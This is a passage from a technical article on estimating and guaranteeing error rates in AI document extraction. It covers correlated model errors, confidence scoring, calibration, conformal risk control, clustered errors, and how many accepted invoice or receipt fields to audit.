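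The formula comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who had pairs of open models judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different developers' families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They conclude that mixing families helps little. It could help more in document extraction. Their models were wrong so often that about half of the overlap was due to chance, whereas at an error rate of 4% the correlation accounts for almost all of it. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared errors by a quarter.

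The correlation may be higher in extraction, however. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 fields from eight orthopaedic studies. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields, and Gemini was also wrong on 15 of those. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.63. At that correlation, two models with 4% error rates would both be wrong on about 25,800 of a million fields, and the second model would be certain to expose only about 14,200 of the first model's 40,000 errors. On another 28 fields, both models gave incomplete answers, often by leaving out a range or a percentage. The sample is small, and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which two medical students and a resident prepared.

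Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. When both models were wrong, more accurate models matched more often, even if they came from different companies.

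### Checking against the page

Software can also run ordinary OCR on the page and search the text for the extracted value. A value that isn't on the page is probably invented or misread, but one that is there may belong to another field. In the OCBC study, 85% to 98% of the extracted values were on the page but only 52% to 64% were right, so at least a third of all the values were on the page but wrong. The search can also miss a correct value if the extraction software has rewritten it. In *VERDICT*, P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) found no match on the page for 688 of 1,263 values in one currency field.

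The arithmetic checks described earlier can't catch a misread account number, but some account numbers contain check digits. An IBAN, the international format for account numbers, has two. A program moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides the result by 97, and the remainder has to be 1. A single misread digit always gives a different remainder, but the check can't catch a valid IBAN extracted by mistake, such as the supplier's old one or the customer's own. In the OCBC study, arithmetic and check-digit rules added little because the wrong values were well formed and none of the documents had fields with check digits. Jin and colleagues expect these rules to be more useful on trade orders.

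### The OCBC study

None of these signals is good enough alone, so Jin and colleagues combined them. They tested two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. They grouped 34 measurements of each extracted value into three channels.

The perception channel estimates whether the print was legible. It uses the sharpness of the image around the value, the match between the model's reading and the OCR text, the number of easily confused characters, such as 0 and O, and the model's stated confidence. The validation channel covers formats, sums, check digits and agreement with the second model.

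The layout channel checks whether the value is where such a field normally appears. The software divides the page into a 32 × 32 grid, marks the cells that contain text and finds the 50 past documents with the most similar pattern. It then compares the value's position, relative to the nearest label, with the positions of the same field in those documents. It rejected the printing time in the footer because issue dates rarely appear there. A new supplier's layout has no similar past documents, so the software uses the field's general position instead.

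A model made of decision trees, trained on fields known to be right or wrong, turns the 34 measurements into one probability. If the two extraction models disagree, the system takes the value with the higher probability. Jin and colleagues chose the cut-off with a statistical procedure meant to keep the error rate of accepted fields under a target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) says any practical system should provide this kind of guarantee.

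| Documents | Fields extracted correctly | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, full system | Accepted at a 5% target | Accepted at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 52–54% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.915 | 28.1% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 60–64% | 0.60–0.61 | 0.997 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| Advertising orders | 63–64% | 0.55–0.60 | 0.928 | 41.3% | 70.8% |

Stated confidence alone was enough to accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields at the 10% target and 0.1% to 1.5% at the 5% target. Agreement across repeated answers did worse, allowing no more than 0.2% of fields to be accepted at the 5% target. With the three channels but without the second model's values to choose from, the system accepted 39% to 71% of fields at the 10% target and 21% to 67% at the 5% target. Across the two extraction models and three document sets, AUROC rose from 0.54–0.74 for the models' own signals to 0.90–0.99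 or a little higher.

This is a large improvement, but the 5% target is still five times the 1% limit for an invoice total in the running example, and Jin and colleagues report no stricter target. On real invoices, tightening the target from 10% to 5% reduced coverage by more than two fifths, so little coverage may be left at 1%.

Part of the trouble lies with the extractors. A score can hold values back but can't correct them, so the correct values among those accepted can never exceed the correct values there were to start with. If a share *a* of all fields is right and the selective risk is *r*, then

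coverage ≤ *a* / (1 − *r*)

Qwen got 51.7% of fields right on real invoices, so with a 5% error target even a perfect confidence score could accept no more than about 54% of fields. The three channels accepted 20.7%. On synthetic invoices they accepted 62.4%, against a ceiling of about 63%, but those invoices come from clean templates, so the result is weak evidence of how the channels would perform in a real mailroom. The software in the running example gets 96% of fields right, which would put the ceiling at 97% for a 1% error target. It is unknown how close a system like OCBC's would get to that ceiling, because its errors would be fewer and perhaps harder to spot.

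### ExtractConf

Kumar's system, ExtractConf, reads each document twice with the same model. The first prompt asks for a particular field, and the model tends to invent a value if the field is absent. The second asks for a list of everything in the document, and the model tends to overlook things that are not prominent. A value that appears only in the first reading is therefore suspect. A classifier combines the agreement between the two readings with token probabilities, OCR quality and position on the page. On invoices it reached an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.896 for OCR signals alone, 0.744 for repeated answers and 0.705 for token probabilities.

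The headline claim of 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage can't be right. The system extracted about 73.3% of the 267 test fields correctly, or 196 fields. At 80% coverage it would accept 214 fields, so at least 18 of those would be wrong and its accuracy could be at most about 91.6%.

The abstract reports the 99.1% for "the top confidence band" without saying how many fields the band contains. If Kumar measured it on the 267 test fields, it must reflect one error among 106 to 117 accepted fields, which is a coverage of 40% to 44%. Two errors would require more than 200 correct fields in the band, and the test set had only 196. One error in about 110 is also consistent with a true error rate of around 4%. ExtractConf does rank values well, but a company that planned its staffing around 80% coverage would need about three times as many people as planned.

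### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the fields scored 0.9 are right. Good ranking and calibration can each exist without the other. Software that gets 96% of fields right and scores every field 0.96 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which fields to check. Halving every score from a well-calibrated system, so that 0.98 becomes 0.49, leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the scores badly calibrated.

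Both cases occur in practice, in milder forms. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts values into bands by score and averages the gap between the score and the actual accuracy in each band. ExtractConf ranked values well (an AUROC of 0.928), but its scores were off by 0.199 on average. One of the simpler versions of VERDICT, a system that attaches scores to another model's extractions, had a calibration error of 0.008 but ranked values less well (an AUROC of 0.730). Such a score tends to put most values near the overall accuracy, which was 60%, and few near 99%.

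Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Kumar adjusted the scores using a set of fields with known answers, and the calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034 while the AUROC hardly changed (0.926). Such an adjustment cannot improve a poor ranking. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order leaves the accuracy of the accepted set the same.

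A company that sets one cut-off by testing it on labelled documents only needs confidence scores that rank fields by how likely they are to be correct. It needs calibrated scores, which match the actual probability of being correct, if it wants to compare each score directly with the cost rule's limit for that field, or to put fields of different types in one queue ordered by how much money a check would save.

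A cut-off that works on one kind of document can fail on another. P M and colleagues trained VERDICT's scores on invoices and general business documents. Of the values scored at least 0.90, 94.5% were right on new documents of the same kind, but only 81.9% on a set of shareholding notices. Scores based on the model's internal state, the method that worked so well for ApplyBoard, helped most on familiar documents. In one version, their AUROC was 0.914 on those documents and 0.543 on the notices. VERDICT also scores whether it has found the right place on the page. About 120 labelled fields from the notices were enough to raise that score's AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905.

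## Bounding the error rate among accepted fields

To choose a cut-off, a company normally takes some documents with known answers, called the calibration set, and looks for the lowest score above which few enough fields are wrong. This search tends to pick a cut-off that looks better on the calibration set than it really is. If the company tries a hundred cut-offs whose true error rates are all slightly above its target, a few will probably meet the target on the calibration set by chance, and the company will choose one of those.

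Several methods correct for luck in the calibration sample, with two kinds of guarantee. Suppose 100 companies each draw their own calibration set from the same stream of documents and follow the same method. A guarantee on average means that the mean of their error rates is at or below the target, although half of the companies may be above it. A guarantee with a stated probability, such as 90%, means that each company has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the target.

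### The add-one rule

The add-one rule aims at the first kind of guarantee. For a target error rate *α*, it takes the lowest cut-off that satisfies

(1 + wrong accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ *α*

If no cut-off does, people check everything. Adding one to both counts amounts to assuming that the next field will be accepted and wrong.

Suppose a company compares 20 extracted invoice totals with known answers and finds five wrong. It wants an error rate of at most 20% among the totals it accepts. The table shows some of the possible cut-offs.

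| Cut-off | Fields accepted | Wrong | Plain error rate | With one added | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 16.7% | yes |
| 0.94 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 22.2% | no |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% | yes |
| 0.85 | 13 | 2 | 15.4% | 21.4% | no |
| 0.82 | 14 | 2 | 14.3% | 20.0% | yes |
| 0.76 | 16 | 3 | 18.8% | 23.5% | no |
| 0.41 | 20 | 5 | 25.0% | 28.6% | no |

The company would choose 0.82 and accept 14 fields. Going by the plain error rate, it would have chosen 0.76 and accepted 16.

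The answers in the last column alternate because the error rate among accepted fields can rise or fall as the cut-off drops. The add-one rule applies conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average loss below a target, to selective risk. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains that the method's guarantee depends on the loss moving in only one direction as the cut-off changes, and can fail badly otherwise. Suppose that the scores are useless and 12% of fields are wrong whatever their score. With a 10% target, the company should accept nothing. But there is a 32% chance that the nine highest-scored calibration fields are all correct, in which case the rule finds a cut-off and accepts fields, 12% of which are wrong.

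The damage is smaller when the scores rank fields well. For the version of the rule without the added ones, Angelopoulos proves that the error rate exceeds the target by at most

2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × *K* / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of calibration fields, and *K* is the expected largest shift in the cut-off's rank from removing one field. With a 10% target, 999 fields and a *K* of 5, the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that for losses of this kind the excess scales as √(log *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of cut-offs tried. Halving the excess takes four times as many calibration fields, and trying 1,000 cut-offs instead of 10 makes it about 1.7 times as large.

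### Learn-then-Test

The second kind of guarantee goes back to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Earlier work on rejecting doubtful cases mostly required the user to set a penalty for each error and each rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm lets the user choose a target error rate and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, then finds a cut-off for accepting predictions that meets both. They tested it on a network that got about 6.5% of small photographs wrong. With a 1% target and a 0.1% probability of exceeding it, the network accepted 78.6% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong.

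In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a general procedure, which can be applied to document fields, that treats every cut-off as bad until the data show otherwise.

1. The company lists its candidate cut-offs before looking at how each performs on the calibration set.
2. For each candidate, it supposes that the true error rate among accepted fields equals the target, and calculates the probability of seeing as few errors as it saw, or fewer.
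3. It approves the candidates for which this probability is low enough, after allowing for the number of candidates.
4. It uses the approved cut-off that accepts the most fields. If there is none, people check everything.

The probability in step 2 is an exact binomial tail. With *n* accepted fields, *k* of them wrong, it is

P = Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) × *α*^*j* × (1 − *α*)^(*n* − *j*)

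where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* fields out of *n*. Suppose that a cut-off accepts 100 calibration fields and the target is 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, the company would see five or fewer errors 5.8% of the time and six or fewer 11.7% of the time. A company that allows itself a 10% chance of being wrong can therefore approve the cut-off with five errors but not with six. The add-one rule would approve it with nine. In the example of 20 invoice totals, Learn-then-Test approves nothing, since a true error rate of 20% would produce two or fewer errors in 14 fields 45% of the time.

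Each extra candidate is another chance for a bad cut-off to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the allowed 10% by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each must pass at 1%, which permits only three errors in 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a less conservative method when, as here, the company knows in advance which cut-offs are likely to be safest. The company tests them from strictest to loosest, each at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure.

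In practice, tests of this kind are cautious. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied three of them to 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20%. Each approved between 51 and 80 combinations, mostly on tasks that the models already did well. Over five repetitions, the test that approved the most made 409 approvals, and only one exceeded its target on new data, although the method allowed a 10% chance of failure.

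### Three failures on 800 receipts

The binomial formula treats each field as independent evidence, which is reasonable for unrelated photographs but not for ten values read from the same faint scan. Gurram (2026) measured the consequences in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, using 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 shop and restaurant receipts. The model read the OCR text rather than the images, and 49.0% of its values were right. Gurram split the receipts in half at random 40 times, each time choosing cut-offs on one half with a 10% error target and measuring the error rate on the other.

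The first of three problems was clustering. The design effect is the factor by which clustering shrinks the evidence in a sample. If every document has *m* fields and the errors within a document have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If *ρ* is 0.1, a sample of 1,000 fields from 100 invoices with ten fields each has a design effect of 1.9 and carries as much information as 526 independent fields. If the fields on each invoice were always all correct or all wrong, the design effect would be 10, and the sample would carry only as much information as 100 independent fields.

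Gurram's estimates of the design effect ranged from 1.84 to 2.45 across the receipts and two sets of forms, so the calibration sets contained roughly half as much evidence as their size suggested. This can easily change a test's result. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of four or fewer errors in 100 independent fields would be 2.4%, so a set with four errors passes at a 10% target. With a design effect of 2, the evidence is closer to two errors in 50 fields, for which the corresponding probability is 11.2%, and the set fails.

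The add-one rule is affected less on average. In an earlier run with 6,901 fields, its average error rate was 10.5%, and it exceeded the target in half of the splits. Gurram attributes the overshoot to clustering, but the overshoot is small, and the rule doesn't strictly guarantee selective risk even when fields are independent. The harm was clearer when Gurram set separate cut-offs for many small groups of fields, which gave an average error rate of 12.2% and exceeded the target in 78% of the splits.

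A more avoidable failure came from training the scoring model and choosing the cut-off on the same fields. Gurram did this with a decision-tree model that combined several signals into one confidence score. The model had partly memorized those fields, so its scores separated right from wrong values better there than on new receipts. It accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of them were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 95% of the splits. Training on one half of the calibration receipts and choosing the cut-off on the other half reduced the share accepted to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%. A simpler model with five inputs barely overfitted, so a team could use the faulty procedure without noticing the problem until it switched to a more powerful scoring model.

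The last failure involved tied scores. A software fault had set one of the signals to zero for every field, which reduced the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. Two groups of 221 and 183 fields near the top now had identical scores. A cut-off must accept or reject all the fields in a tie. The smallest group it could accept contained 245 fields, 11.4% of them wrong, and no cut-off could pass. Setting the same signal to zero in data without the fault caused the same problem, reducing coverage under a probability guarantee from 3.0% to 0.1%. Companies that rely on a model's stated confidence could get tied scores without any software fault, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. In Gurram's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values.

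### What each guarantee costs

After fixing these problems, Gurram compared guarantees based on increasingly realistic assumptions. All use the 10% target, and any stated probability is 90%.

| Guarantee | Assumption about errors | Coverage | Error rate among accepted fields | Splits above 10%, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average, trained score | Fields are interchangeable | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 |
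| On average, simple score | Fields are interchangeable | 21.2% | 9.5% | 14 |
| With 90% probability | Fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 |
| With 90% probability, corrected for clustering | Fields are independent once the sample is reduced by the design effect | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 |
| With 90% probability, by document | Documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 |

Only part of the fall from 31.8% to 17.1% comes from the stronger guarantee, because the first row uses a better score than the others. With the simple score throughout, the stronger guarantee lowers the figure from 21.2% to 17.1%, and correcting for clustering lowers it to 14.0%. That last drop is small, so a company that tests by field has little excuse for leaving out the correction.

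The method in the last row makes the most believable assumption but is nearly useless. It approved no cut-off in 19 of the 40 splits. The 2.0% error rate counts those splits as zero, and without them it is 3.8%. When Gurram also kept the fields used to fit the score apart from those used to choose the cut-off, coverage fell to 0.6%. This guarantee also covers a slightly different quantity, the average of the error rates of individual receipts, so a receipt with one accepted field counts as much as a receipt with 20.

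The three probability guarantees in the table also use separate cut-offs for three groups of fields, sorted by how clearly the value could be matched to a place on the page. Each group's guarantee has its own 10% chance of failing. When Gurram required the guarantee to hold for all three groups at once with 90% probability, coverage fell from 17.1% to 16.0%. The grouping helped only with Sonnet's results. On the same receipts, the probability guarantees held for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, but none accepted more than 0.5% of either model's fields, so almost every field went to a person. On a set of forms where Sonnet got 67.6% of fields right, a single cut-off did better, accepting 28.0% of fields when the guarantee had to hold with 90% probability and 49.1% when it had to hold only on average.

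These receipts were an unusually hard case. Even with perfect scores, people would have to check at least 46% of the fields, compared with 3% for the invoice software in the running example. This follows from the coverage ceiling in the previous section, which Kotte also derives.

Stricter targets are harder to certify. At a 5% target, Gurram's method that bounds the error rate on average accepted 12.4% of fields, and the one that bounds it with 90% probability accepted 4.7%. The study has no results for a 1% target. Jin and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set the cut-offs in the OCBC study and got much better coverage, but they counted each field separately, although each invoice had about ten. If errors cluster on those invoices as they did on the receipts, the guarantees rest on about half as much evidence as they would if the errors were independent.

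### Errors in the answer key

These error rates depend on the labels that mark each value right or wrong, and Gurram's labels came from a program that compared values with an answer key. To check the labels, three people independently judged 149 fields that the on-average method had accepted, without knowing how the program had marked them. Two of the fields were wrong, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 4.8%.

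According to the program, between 9% and 10% of accepted fields were wrong, or about 14 of the 149. Gurram attributes the difference to the program's harshness, since 21% of the values it marked wrong on the receipts were right, and none of those it marked right were wrong. But removing 21% of 14 errors leaves 11, far more than two. The program's error marks were probably mistaken much more often among accepted fields than among the rest, because high-scoring values are usually right, so when the program marks one wrong, the label is more likely to be at fault. If so, the cut-offs were much stricter than necessary, and people were checking many fields that were safe to accept.

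Some errors may also be labelled as correct, and then the guarantee is false. Suppose clerks label fields with the software's value on the screen and catch 80% of its errors. The other 20% go into the calibration set as correct. A cut-off that appears to meet a 1% target may then have a true error rate of 1.25%, and more calibration data labelled the same way will not reveal the difference. Labelling from the page alone, as in double entry, avoids this.

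### Which fields get a single answer

Conformal risk control developed from conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible answers for each field. The set is chosen so that it contains the right answer at a stated rate, such as 98%. A field can be accepted unchecked if its set has one answer, and goes to a person if it has several.

Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the bank-check paper of that name), applied this method to 1,739 photographed receipts. Their model labels each piece of text on a receipt as, for example, a date, a total or the word that introduces a total. They trained it on 1,167 receipts, then used the 4,074 labelled items on another 100 to find the score that 98% of the correct labels reached. For a new item, the set contains every label with at least that score.

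On 472 test receipts, 70% of items got a single label and another 24% got two. The single labels were correct 98.3% of the time. The results varied by field.

| Type of text | Average number of labels in the set | Right label in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Product price | 1.13 | 99.5% |
| Date | 1.16 | 98.4% |
| Phone number | 1.19 | 99.3% |
| Total | 1.51 | 98.4% |
| Subtotal | 1.54 | 94.0% |
| Tax amount | 1.68 | 97.8% |
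| Word introducing a tip | 1.59 | 90.6% |
| Amount of a tip | 2.24 | 93.1% |

Product prices and dates have a recognizable format and a regular place on the receipt. Tips are rare, so the model had few examples to learn from. It also confused totals, subtotals and product prices, which look alike and often appear close together. The 98% guarantee is an average over all text, so it can hold even if the prediction sets for subtotals and tips miss the right label three or four times as often as 2%.

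The guarantee doesn't directly cover the single-label items, which are the ones a company would accept unchecked. If all the misses, 2% of items, fell among the 70% with a single label, 2.9% of those would be wrong. In this test the misses were spread evenly, and the error rate among single-label items was 1.7%. Tightening the guarantee doesn't necessarily help. At 99%, only 8.36% of items got a single label, and in the worst case 12% of those could be wrong. At 99.5%, no item got a single label, and the average set contained 12 labels.

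Even when a high share of items have sets that contain the right label, many documents can still have errors. On 41.4% of the receipts, at least one item's set did not contain the right label. The calibration set also has Gurram's clustering problem, because its 4,074 items, which Rombach and Mehdiyev consider sufficient, came from only 100 receipts.

### What a manager would take it to mean

Suppose the company in the running example accepts 700,000 fields a year, and a vendor tells its manager that the error rate among them is guaranteed to be at most 1%. For several reasons, this may not mean that at most 7,000 of the accepted values will be wrong, though the manager will probably read it that way.

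The guarantee may hold only on average. Gurram's best method of this kind met its target on average across the 40 splits but missed it in 19 of them, so a manager who relied on it would have had roughly even odds of exceeding the limit. The odds are much better with a 90% guarantee, but a company still can't tell from its calibration set whether that set is misleading.

A guaranteed error rate may be a percentage of all fields rather than of accepted fields. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the risk per accepted case from the total risk across all cases. The total is easier to guarantee, but it can look reassuring when few cases are accepted. Suppose a guarantee limits wrong accepted values to 1% of all million fields, or 10,000. If the company accepts 700,000 fields, up to 1.4% of those could be wrong. If it accepts only 100,000,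 up to 10% could be wrong.

A good overall error rate can also hide a high rate in a critical field such as the account number. Jin and colleagues therefore set their guarantees by type of field, but each type then needs its own calibration data. The limit also applies to the average accepted field, not to the doubtful ones just above the cut-off, which the cost rule covers.

The company can weaken the guarantee by testing repeatedly on the same calibration set. If it tests ten versions of a prompt and keeps one that passes, that version may have passed by luck. If all ten versions were just over the target error rate and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 65%. Learn-then-Test corrects for the number of cut-offs on its list, but not for attempts left out of the count.

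A more accurate version of the vendor's claim would be: "If next year's invoices are like the ones we labelled, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than 1% of the accepted fields will differ from our reviewers' answers." A manager can act on that, but no calibration set can test whether next year's invoices will be like the labelled ones. Every method here assumes that new documents are exchangeable with the calibration documents, meaning that nothing systematic would distinguish the two if they were shuffled together. A new supplier can break this assumption. When Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 exceeded their target.

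Rombach and Mehdiyev suggest recalibrating regularly with recent documents. The sample checks that Jin and colleagues describe at banks can supply the labels for this, because they include fields that the software accepted. If a company recalibrates only on the fields its clerks reviewed because they scored below the cut-off, it has no labels for the accepted ones.

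## How many documents to audit, before and after the change

After choosing a cut-off, a company still needs to test it on fields it didn't use to make that choice. It can draw a random sample of the values the software would accept, have people find the right answers on the page, and count the errors. The sample size depends on the error rate the company wants to rule out and how many errors turn up.

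### When the sample has no errors

Suppose 1% of accepted fields are wrong. One field drawn at random is right with probability 0.99, and *n* of them are all right with probability 0.99^*n*. That is just over 5% for 298 fields and 4.95% for 299. So if the true error rate were 1% or more, fewer than one audit of 299 fields in twenty would come back clean. This is what it means for a clean audit to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. For any limit *ε*, the number needed is

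*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *ε*)

or roughly 3/*ε*. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give 59 fields for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 598 for 0.5%. A 0.1% limit takes 2,995. Account numbers, for which the cost rule gave a limit of 0.05%, would take 5,990.

The number of accepted fields has little effect on how many to audit unless that number is small. The same sample of 299 is enough for 70,000 fields or 700,000. If a company has only 500 accepted renewal dates, checking 226 and finding no errors is enough to show that fewer than five of the 500 are wrong.

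If the audit finds an error, 299 fields no longer prove the point. With a true error rate of 1%, the chance of at most one error in *n* fields is

0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1)

which drops below 5% at 473 fields. Allowing two errors takes 628.

The company has to choose one of these sizes beforehand. If it instead starts with 299 fields and extends the sample to 473 after one error and to 628 after a second, software with a true error rate of 1% would pass at one of those three points about 9% of the time, almost twice the intended risk.

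### Plans borrowed from factories

Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* from NIST, the US standards agency, the American military used it for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship and testing none would have risked failures in battle. An inspector tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defects found. A plan is written as the sample size followed by the number of defects allowed, so the audits above are (299, 0), (473, 1) and (628, 2).

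NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* distinguishes the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad batch, from the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. All three plans have the same consumer's risk at a 1% error rate but differ in how often they pass good software.

| Plan | Passes if 0.1% of fields are wrong | Passes if 0.5% are wrong | Passes if 1% are wrong |
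|---|---|---|---|
| 299 fields, no errors | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 fields, at most one | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 fields, at most two | 97% | 39% | 5% |

Software with half the permitted error rate fails the smallest audit more than three times in four, so a failed small audit may only mean that the sample was too small. A company that expects an error rate of 0.5% and wants to prove that the rate is below 1% should plan to check about 1,940 fields and allow up to 12 errors. Software with a 0.5% error rate would pass that audit about 80% of the time.

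### Drawing the sample

The sample has to come from the accepted fields, because clerks' corrections to the doubtful fields can't show how accurate the accepted ones are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this for filters that choose which items people will review, and an accepted field is in the same position as an item the filter leaves out. If two companies had identical reviewed fields, but every accepted field was right at one and wrong at the other, an audit of the reviewed fields would give the same result for both.

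They also show that, to rule out 7,000 errors among 700,000 accepted fields, any valid audit that passes error-free software 95% of the time must check at least 90 accepted fields on average. The plain audit of 299 checks about three times that many.

Accepted fields include those the software left empty, such as a renewal date recorded as "none", even though these take the longest to audit.

To make the sample random, a program picks the fields from the whole period, since the first 299 fields on a Monday may all come from one supplier. Auditors could save time by checking every field on each invoice they open, but errors cluster within invoices, and with a design effect of 2 they would need about 598 fields instead of 299. That may still be less work, since 598 fields would come from about 60 invoices with ten accepted fields each, while picking 299 fields individually would mean opening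 almost 299 invoices.

The auditor should also work without seeing the software's answer. The extraction vendor Hyperscience builds this into its product by having people type the contents of each sampled field themselves (*Transcription Quality Assurance*, 2026). To allow for errors that auditors miss, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper limit on the error rate by the lowest share of errors the auditors could plausibly catch. If auditors catch 80% of errors, showing that the error rate is at most 1% takes 373 fields with no errors found, and if they catch 31%, the rate for definition errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, it takes 965.

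An audit can also understate errors because of how it scores hard cases. Under the rules in Hyperscience's *Scoring Transcription Accuracy* (2025), two matching entries determine the right answer, and one of them can be the software's own. So if the software and a clerk both read a handwritten 7 as a 1, the field counts as correct. If three people's entries produce no match, or two people call the field illegible, the system drops it from the accuracy figures. If this happened to five of 300 sampled fields and the software got only those five wrong, the report would show no errors, though the sample's true error rate was 1.7%. A cautious company would count dropped fields as errors.

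### Sampling some groups more heavily

A plain random sample contains few fields from small groups. In the earlier example of 700,000 accepted fields, 650,000 had an error rate of 0.1% and the other 50,000 had a rate of 5.7%. A random sample of 299 fields would include about 21 from the smaller group. A stratified sample divides the fields into groups and draws a chosen number from each. With 300 from each group, auditors would find about 17 errors in the small group and usually none in the large one. The company would then know which fields to send back to people.

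To get an overall rate, the company has to weight each group's rate by the group's actual size. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari weight upper limits the same way, splitting the allowed 5% risk between the groups. Here the limits would be about 1.2% for the large group and 8.9% for the small one, which combine to an overall limit of about 1.8%. That is well above the true rate of 0.5%, so stratifying this way is better for finding problems than for certifying the overall rate.

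In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested software they had built to remove names, race and similar details from police reports, so that California prosecutors can make a first charging decision without knowing the suspect's race. A language model judged 4,879 reports, and one person read a small stratified sample to correct for the model's mistakes. The researchers planned to sample 80 of the 2,081 short reports and 20 of the 2,798 long ones. They drew each report independently at those rates, so the sample came to 103 reports instead of 100.

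Because the sampling probabilities are known, each sampled short document represents about 26 documents and each long one about 140. If the reader had found one failure among the short documents and one among the long ones, the estimate would be 166 failures in 4,879 documents, or 3.4%. The unweighted share would be two in 103, or 1.9%.

The study's main result, which covers only long documents, is that 3.3% of narratives still contained something the law requires offices to remove. A person read 25 of those documents. Even if all 25 had been clean, they could have shown only that the failure rate was below about 11%, so the precision of the 3.3% figure comes mostly from the language model's judgements.

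### Auditing after the check is gone

Once nobody checks the accepted fields, the company still needs to notice if the error rate rises, and complaints are a poor signal. Prosecutors' offices that used the redaction software in 2025 flagged incomplete redaction in 0.698% of reports, about a fifth of the rate that Walia and colleagues measured. Their test was stricter than an ordinary reader and used longer documents, which explains some of the gap. But it also used the latest version of the software, which should have made fewer mistakes.

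Suppose the company instead audits 200 accepted fields a week, each drawn individually at random, and raises an alarm if it finds six or more errors. The binomial formula from the previous section gives the chance of each number of errors. The chance of an alarm is one minus the total chance of zero to five errors.

| Errors among 200 fields | If 1% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | under 0.1% |
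| 1 | 27.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 6 or more (alarm) | 1.6% | 93.8% |

If the error rate stays at 1%, the alarm goes off falsely in 1.6% of weeks, or about once every 14 months. If the rate jumps to 5%, the alarm has about a 94% chance of going off in the first full week. A rise to 2% would take almost five weeks to detect on average, because the alarm goes off in only 21% of weeks at that rate. A second alarm, set at 15 errors in any four-week block of 800 fields, would catch a steady 2% error rate in about 63% of blocks and still give false alarms in under 2% of blocks when the rate is 1%.

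Such an audit covers 10,400 fields a year. Even at $1 a field, which allows time to open the invoice and type the value, it would cost $10,400, much less than the $140,000 in checking costs the company saved by accepting 70% of its fields.

A factory can keep a batch in the warehouse until the inspector decides. NIST describes a common procedure in which inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. If the company held each week's 13,500 or so accepted values until the audit was done, and clerks corrected every error in the weeks that failed, the long-run average error rate would not exceed about 1.6%, however bad the software became. But most companies will have used the values before the audit is done. In a week with a 5% error rate, about 670 wrong values would already be in the accounts when the audit detected the problem. The audit limits how long a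 fault lasts, but some faults are too rare for any random sample of this size to find.

### What organizations sample

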